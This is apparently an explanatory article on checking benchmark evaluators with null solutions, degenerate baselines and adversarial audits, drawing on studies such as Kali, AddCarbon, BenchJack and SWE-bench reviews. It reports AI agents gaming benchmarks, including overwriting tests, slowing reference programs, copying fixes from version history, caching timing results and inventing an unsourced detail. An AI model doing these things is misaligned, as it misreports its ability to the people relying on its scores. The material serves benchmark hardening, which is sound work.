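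In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, and the verifier rejected all nine correct candidates. While writing the verifier, the model had tested it on a candidate that was meant to be correct. That candidate never passed, but the model submitted the verifier anyway.

One of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers rejected any repair that touched a file named `__init__.py`, although the correct fix was in such a file. The model had tested the verifier with a trial repair that edited a different file, so the test passed. Running the reference solution would have caught this verifier, but it can't catch every strict one. The model's verifiers accepted 69% of the reference solutions and only 57% of the candidates that took another correct route.

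Zhang and colleagues also found that graders written by AI agents mostly err by rejecting correct work. The two papers share several authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

Both teams also removed or weakened a check in a benchmark's own grader and looked for a candidate whose verdict changed. If none did, the set of candidates was too narrow to show whether that check worked, much as a test suite can miss the deletion of a pseudo-tested method. For example, if a customer-service grader checks both the database and what the agent told the customer, and deleting the second check changes no verdict, the tester needs a candidate that updates the database correctly but tells the customer something false. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to their 222 graders, and each one changed the verdict on at least one candidate.

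### Runs that crash and count as passes

A broken candidate can also stop the scoring run, for example by crashing the program or preventing the tests from starting. Many graders look for failures, so if the run stops before reporting any, they record a pass. GenProg's crashing PHP program and MLE-bench's missing scores were both errors of this kind.

Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their 267 initial tasks because of faults in the source material, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. Another task was to strip harmful scripts from web pages. Its grader opened each page in a browser and looked for a pop-up alert. When the browser failed to start, no alert appeared, and the page passed.

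A candidate that changed nothing could pass the three excluded tasks that came from SWE-bench. SWE-bench requires some tests to fail at the start, which should have made this impossible. But the grader misread part of the test output, and it gave full marks when it had no tests to count. Running the null solution is therefore necessary even when a benchmark's rules should prevent it from passing.

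A grader can lose test results even when nothing crashes. In their work on UTBoost, Yu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's code for reading test logs misread results that were spread over two lines. In one task it recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a description, as the name of a test. Errors like this affected the stored test lists of 54% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and correcting the log-reading code exposed 79 wrong repairs in that benchmark.

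As with do-nothing candidates, the fix is to give credit only for evidence of success. The evaluator needs a list of tests that must all run and report a pass, so that a missing, skipped or interrupted test counts as a failure. A tester can check this by submitting a program with a syntax error, one that quits halfway through the tests, and one that never finishes.

The opposite rule applies when testing whether a check can reject bad work. If the check crashes on a broken candidate, the crash shouldn't count as a correct rejection, because it doesn't show that the check can detect the fault. Yin and colleagues follow this rule, as does a November 2026 method for building long tasks.

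### Leaving out the key step

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, had an AI agent build 105 long command-line tasks, most of them in six parts. Each part contains a *key step*, where the usual approach fails in that particular software and only running the commands reveals the problem. The agent had to write checks that fail both before any work on the part is done and after all of it except the key step is done.

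In one part, for instance, the candidate has to pack installed software into an archive that works when unpacked elsewhere. A plain archive unpacks without an error, but its files still refer to the old location, so the key step is to rewrite those references. A check that the archive exists and unpacks would correctly fail before any work is done, but it would pass a candidate that skipped the key step. Capable agents are much more likely to submit such a candidate than to submit nothing.

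Huang and colleagues tested the checks by replaying the reference solutions with pieces removed:

| What they removed | Checks failed, as they should |
|---|---|
| All work on the part | 601 of 602 (99.8%) |
| The key step | 598 of 604 (99.0%) |
| The whole previous part | 462 of 501 (92.2%) |
| An event the task asked for, such as a restart | 158 of 165 (95.8%) |

A task qualified if its full reference solution passed, regardless of how these replays turned out, so the few parts whose checks missed the omission stayed in. A builder could easily require the replays, since they need only the solution and the checks.

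The 99.0% is also less reassuring than it looks. The same agent wrote the solution, marked the key step and wrote the checks, so the figure mainly shows that the checks match the agent's own idea of what is difficult. If the agent overlooked an important step, the replays would probably not reveal that. Zhang and colleagues avoided this dependence by dropping lines from correct repairs without regard to their importance, but someone then has to sort out the lines that didn't matter. Neither method produces a candidate that attempts every step but gets one wrong, so a builder also needs mutants like those in SWE-ABS.

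## Crude methods that match sophisticated search

Besides a single worthless answer, a tester can score a degenerate baseline, a whole search method that has the same evaluator and budget as the serious method but leaves out whatever should make the serious method good. If the baseline does equally well, the evaluator may be crediting bad work, and then neither method's results mean much. Or the problem may be easy, and then the results are sound but the sophistication was unnecessary. The tied scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

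### Program repair by deletion

GenProg, the repair tool that made a sorting program return an empty list, edits a faulty program by copying, deleting and reordering its existing code. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They call a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the correct output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it removes the defect.

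GenProg should have accepted only plausible patches, but just 110 of the 414 it accepted were plausible. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image library, 73 checked only that the program reported a normal finish, so a wrong image could pass. The script that checked patches to the PHP language ran on the patched copy of PHP, so a bad patch could also disrupt the script.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, a repair tool that can do nothing else. It works like this:

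1. Rank the program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the failure, and keep the top 500.
2. Force each `if` condition among them to be always true, then always false.
3. Insert an early return before each statement.
4. Remove each statement.
5. Accept a patch if the program then passes every test.

Kali does not evolve patches. Where it found a patch, it had fewer than 1,700 candidates to choose from, while the earlier tools apparently had tens of thousands. Kali usually took tens of minutes. The table also includes RSRepair, which searches at random instead of evolving patches, and AE, which tries to skip patches equivalent to ones it has already tried.

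| Tool | Defects attempted | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Kali searched with repaired test scripts, while GenProg had used the faulty ones and may have stopped at a bad patch before reaching a plausible one. But Qi and colleagues later reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests wherever it had produced an incorrect patch, and it found patches for only two defects, both already among the 18. GenProg also had an advantage, because a developer had to tell it which file to change, while Kali searched the whole program.

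Kali's results show that the test suites were very weak. For 24 defects, the tests accepted a program that was still incorrect after Kali removed some of its code. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature removed the failure. In libtiff, a check against oversized numbers was wrong, and the patches deleted the check, which brought back a security hole that lets a remote attacker run their own code. These features resemble the pseudo-tested methods described earlier, whose contents a tester can delete without any test failing.

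Better tests led GenProg to a real fix in a small case but not on the larger benchmark, which suggests that weak tests were not the only problem. Weimer recounts a web server with five tests and a bug in how it handled POST requests, which send data to a site. GenProg removed support for POST requests altogether, but found a good repair after someone added a sixth test. On the larger benchmark, the stronger tests led to 13 new patches, all incorrect. Qi and colleagues added two more tests to catch those, and GenProg then found no patches.

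They suggest two reasons. GenProg may have had few correct patches within reach. A later tool, SPR, could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only three of those patches. The fitness function also gave evolution little guidance. It counted passed tests, and for most defects only one test failed at the start, so no candidate could score between the broken program and a patch that passed every test. Evolution without intermediate scores is close to random search, and RSRepair's developers reported that random search needed fewer tries than GenProg.

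In partial defence of GenProg, its developers Le Goues and colleagues argue that deleting code is sometimes a reasonable repair, especially when a security hole is severe and nobody is available to fix it properly. In one case study, a patch closed a hole in PHP but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. They replayed recorded traffic that included 12,000 PHP requests, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. This is good evidence for that patch, but it came from the recorded traffic. The test suite alone couldn't have distinguished this deletion from the one that reopened the hole in libtiff.

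A crude method also misses some faults that a cleverer search finds. One example is the fault exploited by the program described earlier, which deleted the files of expected output. Weimer's first-hand account attributes that program to GenProg and adds that it output nothing itself. An empty program would have failed because it would have left the expected output in place. Kali would probably have missed the fault too, since it can only remove what a program already does.

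### Adding one carbon atom

Drug researchers use generative models to propose new molecules. Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018), in *GuacaMol*, set out a standard benchmark for these models. One part gives a model a training set of known molecules and asks for new ones with the same chemical character. It has five measures, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Validity** is the share of outputs that describe a possible molecule.
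- **Uniqueness** is the share that don't repeat one another.
- **Novelty** is the share that are absent from the training set.
- **KL divergence** compares the spread of properties such as molecular weight in the two sets. For a property with distribution *P* in one set and *Q* in the other, it is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all values, which is zero when the distributions match. GuacaMol converts it so that 1 is best.
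- **Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD)** feeds both sets to ChemNet, a neural network that predicts biological activity, and compares the averages and spreads of its internal signals. As *SmileyLlama* explains, the score is exp(−0.2 × distance).

Brown and colleagues included their own degenerate baseline, which returns random molecules from the training set. It gets nearly full marks on everything except novelty, where it gets zero, so the benchmark does detect plain copying.

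In 2019 Philipp Renz and colleagues tried a slightly less plain copier, AddCarbon. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, in a notation called SMILES. AddCarbon picks a training molecule, inserts one "C", for carbon, at a random place in the text, and returns the result if it is valid and not in the training set. For instance, ethanol is `CCO`, and an extra carbon can turn it into `CCCO`, which is propanol. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, gives AddCarbon's scores beside those of the original models:

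| Measure | Training molecules | AddCarbon | LSTM | VAE | Graph MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| Uniqueness | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Novelty | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.994 |
| KL divergence | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.522 |
| FCD | 0.929 | 0.871 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.015 |

The LSTM and VAE are neural networks, and Graph MCTS is a tree search. On FCD, AddCarbon beat every real generator except the LSTM, and two of the generators it beat are not in the table.

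AddCarbon gets full marks for validity and novelty because it discards any molecule that is invalid or already in the training set. It does well on the other measures because one extra carbon barely changes a molecule's properties. The novelty measure is the weak point because it checks only for exact matches. Brown and colleagues wanted it to reward models that cover a wide range of possible molecules, and AddCarbon covers almost none. A molecule written as 50 characters has 51 places for an extra carbon, so each such training molecule leads to at most 51 new ones, while estimates of the number of drug-like molecules start at 10^24.

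Renz and colleagues recommend measuring the probability a model assigns to real molecules that were not in its training set. AddCarbon should do terribly on this test, since it can only produce molecules one carbon away from the training set. But the test only works for models that assign probabilities to molecules, and many generators don't.

The old measures are still in use. The best scores among the nine generators listed in *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry* (2026) are 0.844 on FCD and 0.977 on KL divergence. AddCarbon scored higher on both in 2019, although the settings may differ. *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) reports the scores of training molecules beside those of its models, and separately compares only the novel molecules. Both are sensible precautions against copying, but they would not catch AddCarbon, because all its molecules count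 as novel.

### Random search for neural networks

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. An optimizer proposes a layout, trains a network with that layout, and uses the network's accuracy to decide what to propose next. The crude version proposes layouts at random.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search on two standard benchmarks, one for predicting text and the other, CIFAR-10, for classifying small pictures. Following the same stages as DARTS, an established search method, they searched on a version of the task that needed less compute, retrained the best layouts from several searches, and then evaluated the winner in full. One version of their random search used weight sharing, in which all the layouts reuse parts of a single trained network. It equalled the best published results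 on text and matched DARTS and SNAS, another established method, on pictures.

Li and Talwalkar started from the settings DARTS used and adjusted them until random search matched the more sophisticated methods. This shows that random search can keep up when tuned, which is a weaker result than keeping up without tuning. The developers of the sophisticated methods presumably tuned theirs too.

This tie is unlike Kali's, because nothing suggests that the networks were bad. A network that classifies unfamiliar pictures correctly is doing the task, however someone found its layout. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) offers a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers had limited the search to layouts already known to perform well, so most random choices would be good too.

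The survey also points out that published experiments differed greatly in which layouts they allowed, how long they searched and how they prepared the training images. A reader comparing two published scores couldn't tell how much the search itself had contributed. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) avoided this by running evolution, reinforcement learning and random search under identical conditions. Its random search was equally likely to pick any layout the others could reach.

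### Asking a language model many times

The same question has come up with *code evolution*, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the best-scoring ones go back into its instructions. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared three code evolution systems, ShinkaEvolve, AIDE and ADAS, with two much simpler methods. *Independent sampling* asks the model for many programs separately and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, regardless of score, and asks for another batch.

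| Task | Budget | Code evolution system | Independent sampling did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimization heuristics | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These baselines search crudely, but every sample comes from a capable language model, so independent sampling is far stronger than the random guessing in earlier sections. Independent sampling still lost eight of ten machine learning competitions to AIDE, which suggests that seeing earlier attempts helps on those tasks. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models, which are now old, and ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost, so its results on those problems could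 easily have been lucky or unlucky.

A weak evaluator probably doesn't explain the mathematical results. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short script can check that no circles overlap and add up the radii, so a higher score means a better packing.

Giving one search more help than another can also make it look better. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for the circle problem include expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in one of three with a plain description of the problem. A developer who gives hints to the new system but not the baseline could mistake the effect of the hints for the effect of the search.

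### Weak evaluator or easy problem?

The most direct way to find out whether a crude method's winners are good is to check them with something that neither method could search against. Qi and colleagues did this by checking whether each patch was correct, not just whether it passed the tests. Where nobody can judge the winners by hand, a second evaluator can help. For each of three drug targets, Renz and colleagues trained one model on half of the known data and a control model on the other half. Three optimizers searched for molecules that the first model scored highly, and the control model scored the same molecules. For all three targets, the first score climbed faster than the control score, which sometimes stalled or fell while the first kept rising. A crude method that ties with a sophisticated one on the first score and also does well on the control score is probably finding good candidates.

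It is also informative to repair the evaluator and run both methods again. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, ADAS and independent sampling to design scaffolds, which here are programs that call a language model several times to answer a competition maths question. The searches picked winners after only a few noisy trials, so some won by luck, as the best of many random candidates does. The accuracy of every automated winner fell by more than 10% from the questions used in the search to a fresh set, and all of them did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winners ten times each, ShinkaEvolve's winner had a 49% chance of beating independent sampling's in a given run.

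The researchers then changed the evaluation so that the most promising scaffolds got extra trials before the final choice. With this change, independent sampling chose a better scaffold than any of the earlier searches had, and its performance held up on the fresh questions. The earlier evaluation had been too noisy to distinguish good scaffolds from lucky ones. Even so, the better scaffold only performed about as well as a vote over ten answers, which takes a few lines of code and no search.

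Once the evaluator is sound, the next thing to change is the problem's formulation. On a mathematical inequality where a smaller bound is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521, improving slightly on the earlier 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let programs search a wider class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and the baselines all reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. The original formulation had limited every method, so the tie was weak evidence about which search was better.

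Two methods can tie on a hard problem while both are far from the best known answer. Another problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Both baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert help.

Kali and GenProg still effectively tie when their patches are judged on correctness rather than plausibility, with three correct repairs against two. Better tests would not break the tie. It is partly due to the benchmark, because 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program does, with no bug to fix. But Prophet, which learned from successful human patches what a correct one tends to look like, produced correct patches for 14 defects on the same benchmark. The benchmark could therefore distinguish better methods from worse ones, as long as somebody checked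 whether the patches were correct.

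## What a null-solution test can and cannot prove

Failing a null-solution test is more informative than passing one. If a worthless candidate earns credit, something is almost certainly wrong. If none does, the evaluator has passed an easy test, and the value of that result depends on how much optimization pressure the evaluator will later face.

### When a worthless candidate scores

The case against an evaluator that fails the test has three premises:

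1. The candidate deserves no credit.
2. The evaluator gave it credit.
3. A sound evaluator never gives credit to a candidate that deserves none.

If all three premises are true, the evaluator is unsound, and one example is enough to show it. The third premise is true almost by definition, provided that "credit" means points beyond what guessing would earn, so mistakes come from the first two.

The assumption that a null candidate is wrong is least reliable for candidates broken on purpose. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on Veritas, checked the official tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0 by damaging correct solutions, either cutting the reference script short or altering one of its output files. The tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged solutions, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a printed message. On TB-Science, a related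 set of scientific tasks, 41 of the 46 accepted solutions were correct. Across both sets, blaming the evaluator for every acceptance would have been wrong five times out of six. An empty candidate can also be correct when the right response is to do nothing.

The second premise fails when the points came from somewhere other than the scoring rules. If a correct candidate ran earlier in the same environment, the evaluator may be scoring what that candidate left behind, so a tester should start from a fresh environment. An AI judge may also be inconsistent. On MCP-Atlas, where one judge marks answers to 500 tasks, Zhang and colleagues submitted identical input twice with the judge's randomness set to zero, and the verdict changed on 72 tasks. A null solution that passes once might fail on the next try, so the tester should also repeat the run. The tester's own set-up can be at fault too. On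 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution failed, produced no verdict or couldn't run in Zhang and colleagues' environment, and they drew no conclusions about the evaluators of those tasks.

Proving that an evaluator has a fault doesn't show that published scores are too high. Shao and colleagues ask an auditor to establish three facts: the benchmark contained a shortcut, the agent used it during the run, and the score overstated the agent's ability as a result. A null solution that earns points shows that a shortcut exists, but finding out whether real agents benefited from it requires examining their runs.

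### When no null solution scores

The opposite argument is tempting after a clean test:

1. None of the null solutions scored.
2. If the evaluator gave credit to worthless candidates, at least one of these would have scored.
3. So the evaluator gives no credit to worthless candidates.

An evaluator that passes a null-solution test may still give credit to candidates that don't do the task. Passing would rule this out only if the tester's few candidates included one for every way of scoring without doing the task, which is almost never the case.

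A do-nothing agent reveals only some of an evaluator's flaws, as Zhang and colleagues' results on τ²-bench show. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, they derived several candidates from the reference solution, including *near-misses*, which leave out one step or get one value slightly wrong. The do-nothing agent got full marks on 23 airline tasks, compared with 19 in the original τ-bench. On another 33 tasks, the evaluator correctly failed the do-nothing agent but passed at least one near-miss, so testing with the do-nothing agent alone would have missed the flaw. On those tasks, the evaluator caught only 53% of the near-misses on average.

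Adding one broken candidate per task can still leave weak tests undetected. On 138 of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the official tests consistently rejected both the empty repair and, wherever Zhang and colleagues could build one, a correct repair with a line deleted. Yet the stronger tests in SWE-ABS indicated that the official tests for half of the benchmark's 500 tasks had accepted at least one wrong repair by a leading agent. Deleting a line probably causes more obvious failures than a capable agent's mistakes, which tend to appear only in unusual cases.

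### How rare a fault the test can find

Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of random candidates. The chance that *n* independent random trials include at least one false acceptance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same formula gives an optimizer's chance of finding one by chance. The table compares a test of 300 trials with two searches.

| Share of random candidates wrongly accepted | 300 trials reveal the fault | 10,000 tries hit it | 1,000,000 tries hit it |
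|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The test reliably finds common faults, which are also the ones a search reaches first. In the third row, however, it almost always misses the fault, while the longer search almost always hits it.

A clean test does put a limit on *p*, the chance that the evaluator wrongly accepts a candidate. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is about 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 1%. That is a weak guarantee for a long search, because a million tries at 1% would produce about 10,000 false acceptances. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in *N* tries to 5%, *p* has to be below about 0.05/*N*. Confirming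 that takes roughly 60*N* clean trials, or 60 million for a million-try search.

The formula also overstates the strength of the test because it assumes independent random candidates. Submitting the same empty file 300 times to a consistent evaluator amounts to one trial. If a tester tries five different null solutions and treats them as random draws, a clean result only limits *p* to 45%.

Second, the formula assumes that the optimizer and the tester draw from the same pool of candidates, but an optimizer usually draws from a much better one. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had AI agents attack KernelBench, which rewards a program for running faster than a reference program. On one task, a flaw in the grader let a candidate slow the reference program down. Agents that could not see the grading code failed to find the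 flaw in 49 attempts, while agents that could read the code exploited it twice. The 49 failures put an upper limit of about 6% on the success rate of similar attempts, but no limit on the success rate of an attacker who knows where to look.

### What a deliberate search finds

An *adversarial audit* is a deliberate search for ways to score without doing the task. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which automates this search. An AI coding agent studies how a benchmark is scored, looks for flaws, and writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything. The program must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent during a run.

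BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine of them, programs that solved no tasks got near-perfect scores. Two of the nine, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, already had a rule meant to exclude any task that a do-nothing agent passes. An evaluator can therefore pass a null-solution test and still give almost full marks to a program that solves nothing.

Wang and colleagues sort flaws into eight classes. The last column of the table counts the benchmarks where each class was a main cause of the high score. Some benchmarks had two main causes.

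| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Could a null solution trigger it? | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent shares an environment with the evaluator and can alter what it relies on | No | 4 |
| Trust in the agent's output | The evaluator believes a result that the agent could have written itself | Sometimes, if it includes a false report of success | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get hold of the reference answers | No | 2 |
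| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs text supplied by the agent | No | 2 |
| Weak string matching | A reply scores by containing common answers | Yes, a constant that lists answers | 1 |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The evaluator skips a check or checks something easier than the task | Yes, often an empty or malformed one | 1 |
| Instructions to an AI judge | The judge takes a candidate's text for its own instructions | Only one written for the purpose | 0 |
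| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | No | 0 |

Null solutions can readily trigger only two of the eight classes, and each of those two was a main cause on just one benchmark. There were many gaps in the evaluation logic, but most affected few tasks. Isolation failures were fewer but tended to affect every task in a benchmark. So a null-solution test may find many of an evaluator's flaws and still miss those with the largest effect on the score.

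How weak a benchmark appears also depends on how much the attacker knows. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to pass tasks by any shortcut, but did not show them the grading code. The models found a shortcut on 323 of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks (16%), including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (15%). BenchJack, which reads the code, got a near-perfect score on a version of Terminal-Bench that also has 89 tasks. Each result describes what one kind of search found, so neither is the benchmark's true rate of false acceptance. A clean null-solution test is limited in the same way.

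Audits can also suggest null solutions that nobody had thought to try. Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent read the evaluators of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult professional work. They ran candidates and confirmed that 27 of the 82 evaluators accepted a wrong candidate or rejected a correct one. One evaluator gave full marks when every transaction in a data set was assigned to "unknown customer". Another did not penalise false entries in a list of genes, so naming every gene should have lost no marks. Both candidates are constants. But only 158 of the agent's 723 suspected faults survived a second AI agent's attempt to refute them, so a fault suspected from reading the code needs to be confirmed by running a candidate and checking that it scores.

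### Repairs and repeat attacks

After a repair, a tester usually reruns the candidate that exposed the fault, but Wang and colleagues' results show that this is not enough. After an AI agent patched each benchmark, BenchJack's original program scored almost nothing on nearly all of them. They then ran BenchJack again on the patched versions and let it look for new exploits. The share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack found other ways to exploit the evaluator.

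The four that held up were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of attack and repair brought all four below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld to zero. Wang and colleagues credit designs that keep the agent away from the evaluator and use strict, predictable scoring. They argue that when the agent and the evaluator share an environment, a patch can't restore the separation and the benchmark needs a redesign. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, because they also list an isolation failure as a main flaw of SWE-bench Pro. Zero here means that one system found no further way to attack the benchmark in three rounds, so the second argument still applies, though with a much stronger attacker.

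### Sorting a set of known faults

The faults described in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* can be sorted the same way. The table includes CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. The researchers repaired it using their own checklist.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores | Null solution that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
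| τ-bench | Refusal tasks pass if the database doesn't change | Up to 38 points too high | Empty |
| WebArena | The evaluator accepts blank replies and lists of answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | Empty or constant |
| KernelBench | Test inputs never vary in shape | About 31 points too high | Broken: works for one shape only |
| CVE-Bench | The check looks for a command in a log without confirming that it ran | 32.5 points too high | Broken: includes the command but never runs it |
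| CVE-Bench | Agents can reach a target server without attacking anything | 10 points too high | Broken: contacts the server directly |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can replace the tests | A perfect score is possible with no work | None |
| OSWorld | Websites changed after release, so checks fail on good work | 28 points too low in one section | None |

Empty or constant candidates would have revealed the first two. Revealing the next three requires a candidate built with some idea of what the evaluator might fail to check, and a tester who knew nothing about graphics chips would be unlikely to think of a program that works for only one shape.

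SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has a fault that no null solution reveals. Its tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the contents without the password. An agent that replaced them with tests that always pass would score 100%. Empty, constant, random and broken submissions don't change the tests and presumably fail them, so they would score close to zero. The fault only affects the score if an agent tampers with the tests during the run, and null solutions take no actions during the run.

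### Passes that agents did not earn

Another way to find faults is to examine runs that passed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 passing runs from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They call a pass *unearned* if it doesn't reflect a real solution to the intended task. An unearned pass is also a *violation* if the record shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the score. AI judges read each run and treated it as legitimate unless they found evidence that it wasn't.

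On SWE-bench Pro, violations rose steeply with newer models and then fell. Among tasks that both models passed, Claude Opus 4.7 had violations on 24% and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. OpenAI's models went from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for the next releases were 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. These releases also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains little of the fall. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had violations on 67%. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behaviour, because access to the internet and to each project's version history varied between the groups of runs.

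In many of these cases, the agent copied the project's own fix from the version history. The copied fix works, so the tests were right to pass it as a repair. But passing did not show that the agent had the skill being tested, a link the checklist study calls task validity. A null solution can't reveal this problem, because the evaluator gave no credit to worthless submissions. A null solution would have scored the same throughout the rise from 24% to 73%, because only the models changed.

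Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems. In 331 of 494 passing runs (67%), they found evidence of a shortcut, most often that the agent had located the source paper and copied its solution. Without access to the source, the score on the same tasks was 0.447 lower. Shao and colleagues also record how active the agent was in each case. Null solutions cover only the least active extreme, such as the empty chapter summary that got full marks on WildClawBench with no strategy, and would miss cases like the agent in a timing benchmark that stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up when the clock was running.

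Some unearned passes are closer to null solutions. In one run on MCP Atlas, an agent fetched a web page and received only its opening words, but still claimed that a work of art was number 17 on the page's list and added a gallery number with no source. In another benchmark, an agent put seven requested tests in a new file, although the marking criteria required an existing one. Luo and colleagues count these as weaknesses in the evaluator because they found no proof that either agent was trying to cheat. A deliberately broken candidate could have exposed both weaknesses.

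The AI judges' labels are probably reliable for clear cases and less so for doubtful ones. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs separately and agreed on 31. The judges matched all 31, but the other eight had no agreed label to check them against.

Luo and colleagues also followed three tasks through repair. On one, they blocked the recorded route to the answer, and replaying the old run no longer retrieved anything. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After they removed the copy, none of four new attempts accessed the hidden test, and one passed legitimately. Replaying an exploit, like running a null solution, checks only one known route, so it took fresh attempts to show that another was open.

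### Good work that fails

Every kind of evidence so far concerns credit that candidates shouldn't have received. The opposite error is false rejection, which null solutions can't reveal.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for this error in 150 runs marked as failures on five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two AI judges reviewed every run. Two groups of people, who didn't see the AI judges' labels, reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the AI judges disagreed.

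| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Evaluator rejected good work | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the evaluator marked the answer wrong. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. On AssistantBench, CAPTCHAs and broken search engines blocked the agents.

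The overall rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%, and the figures for single benchmarks rest on a few dozen runs each. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the reviewer. But even the low end matters. If an agent officially solves 40% of tasks and about a tenth of its failures are really successes, it actually solves 46%.

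Reviewing failures requires a full record of each run. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one AI judge spotted 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other spotted 6 instead of 10. Their sample contained only runs marked as failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often an evaluator accepts wrong solutions.

As with the verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote, a reference solution catches only some false rejections. OSWorld's evaluators rejected valid solutions that took an unexpected route, but they would have passed a reference solution that took the expected one. Zhang and colleagues tested the MCP-Atlas judge with both reference answers and paraphrases. It accepted every part of the word-for-word reference answer on 475 of the 500 tasks, but it rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. The judge's instructions allowed numbers to be off by up to 5%, but on 100 tasks it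 rejected numbers that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted numbers that were 6% off.

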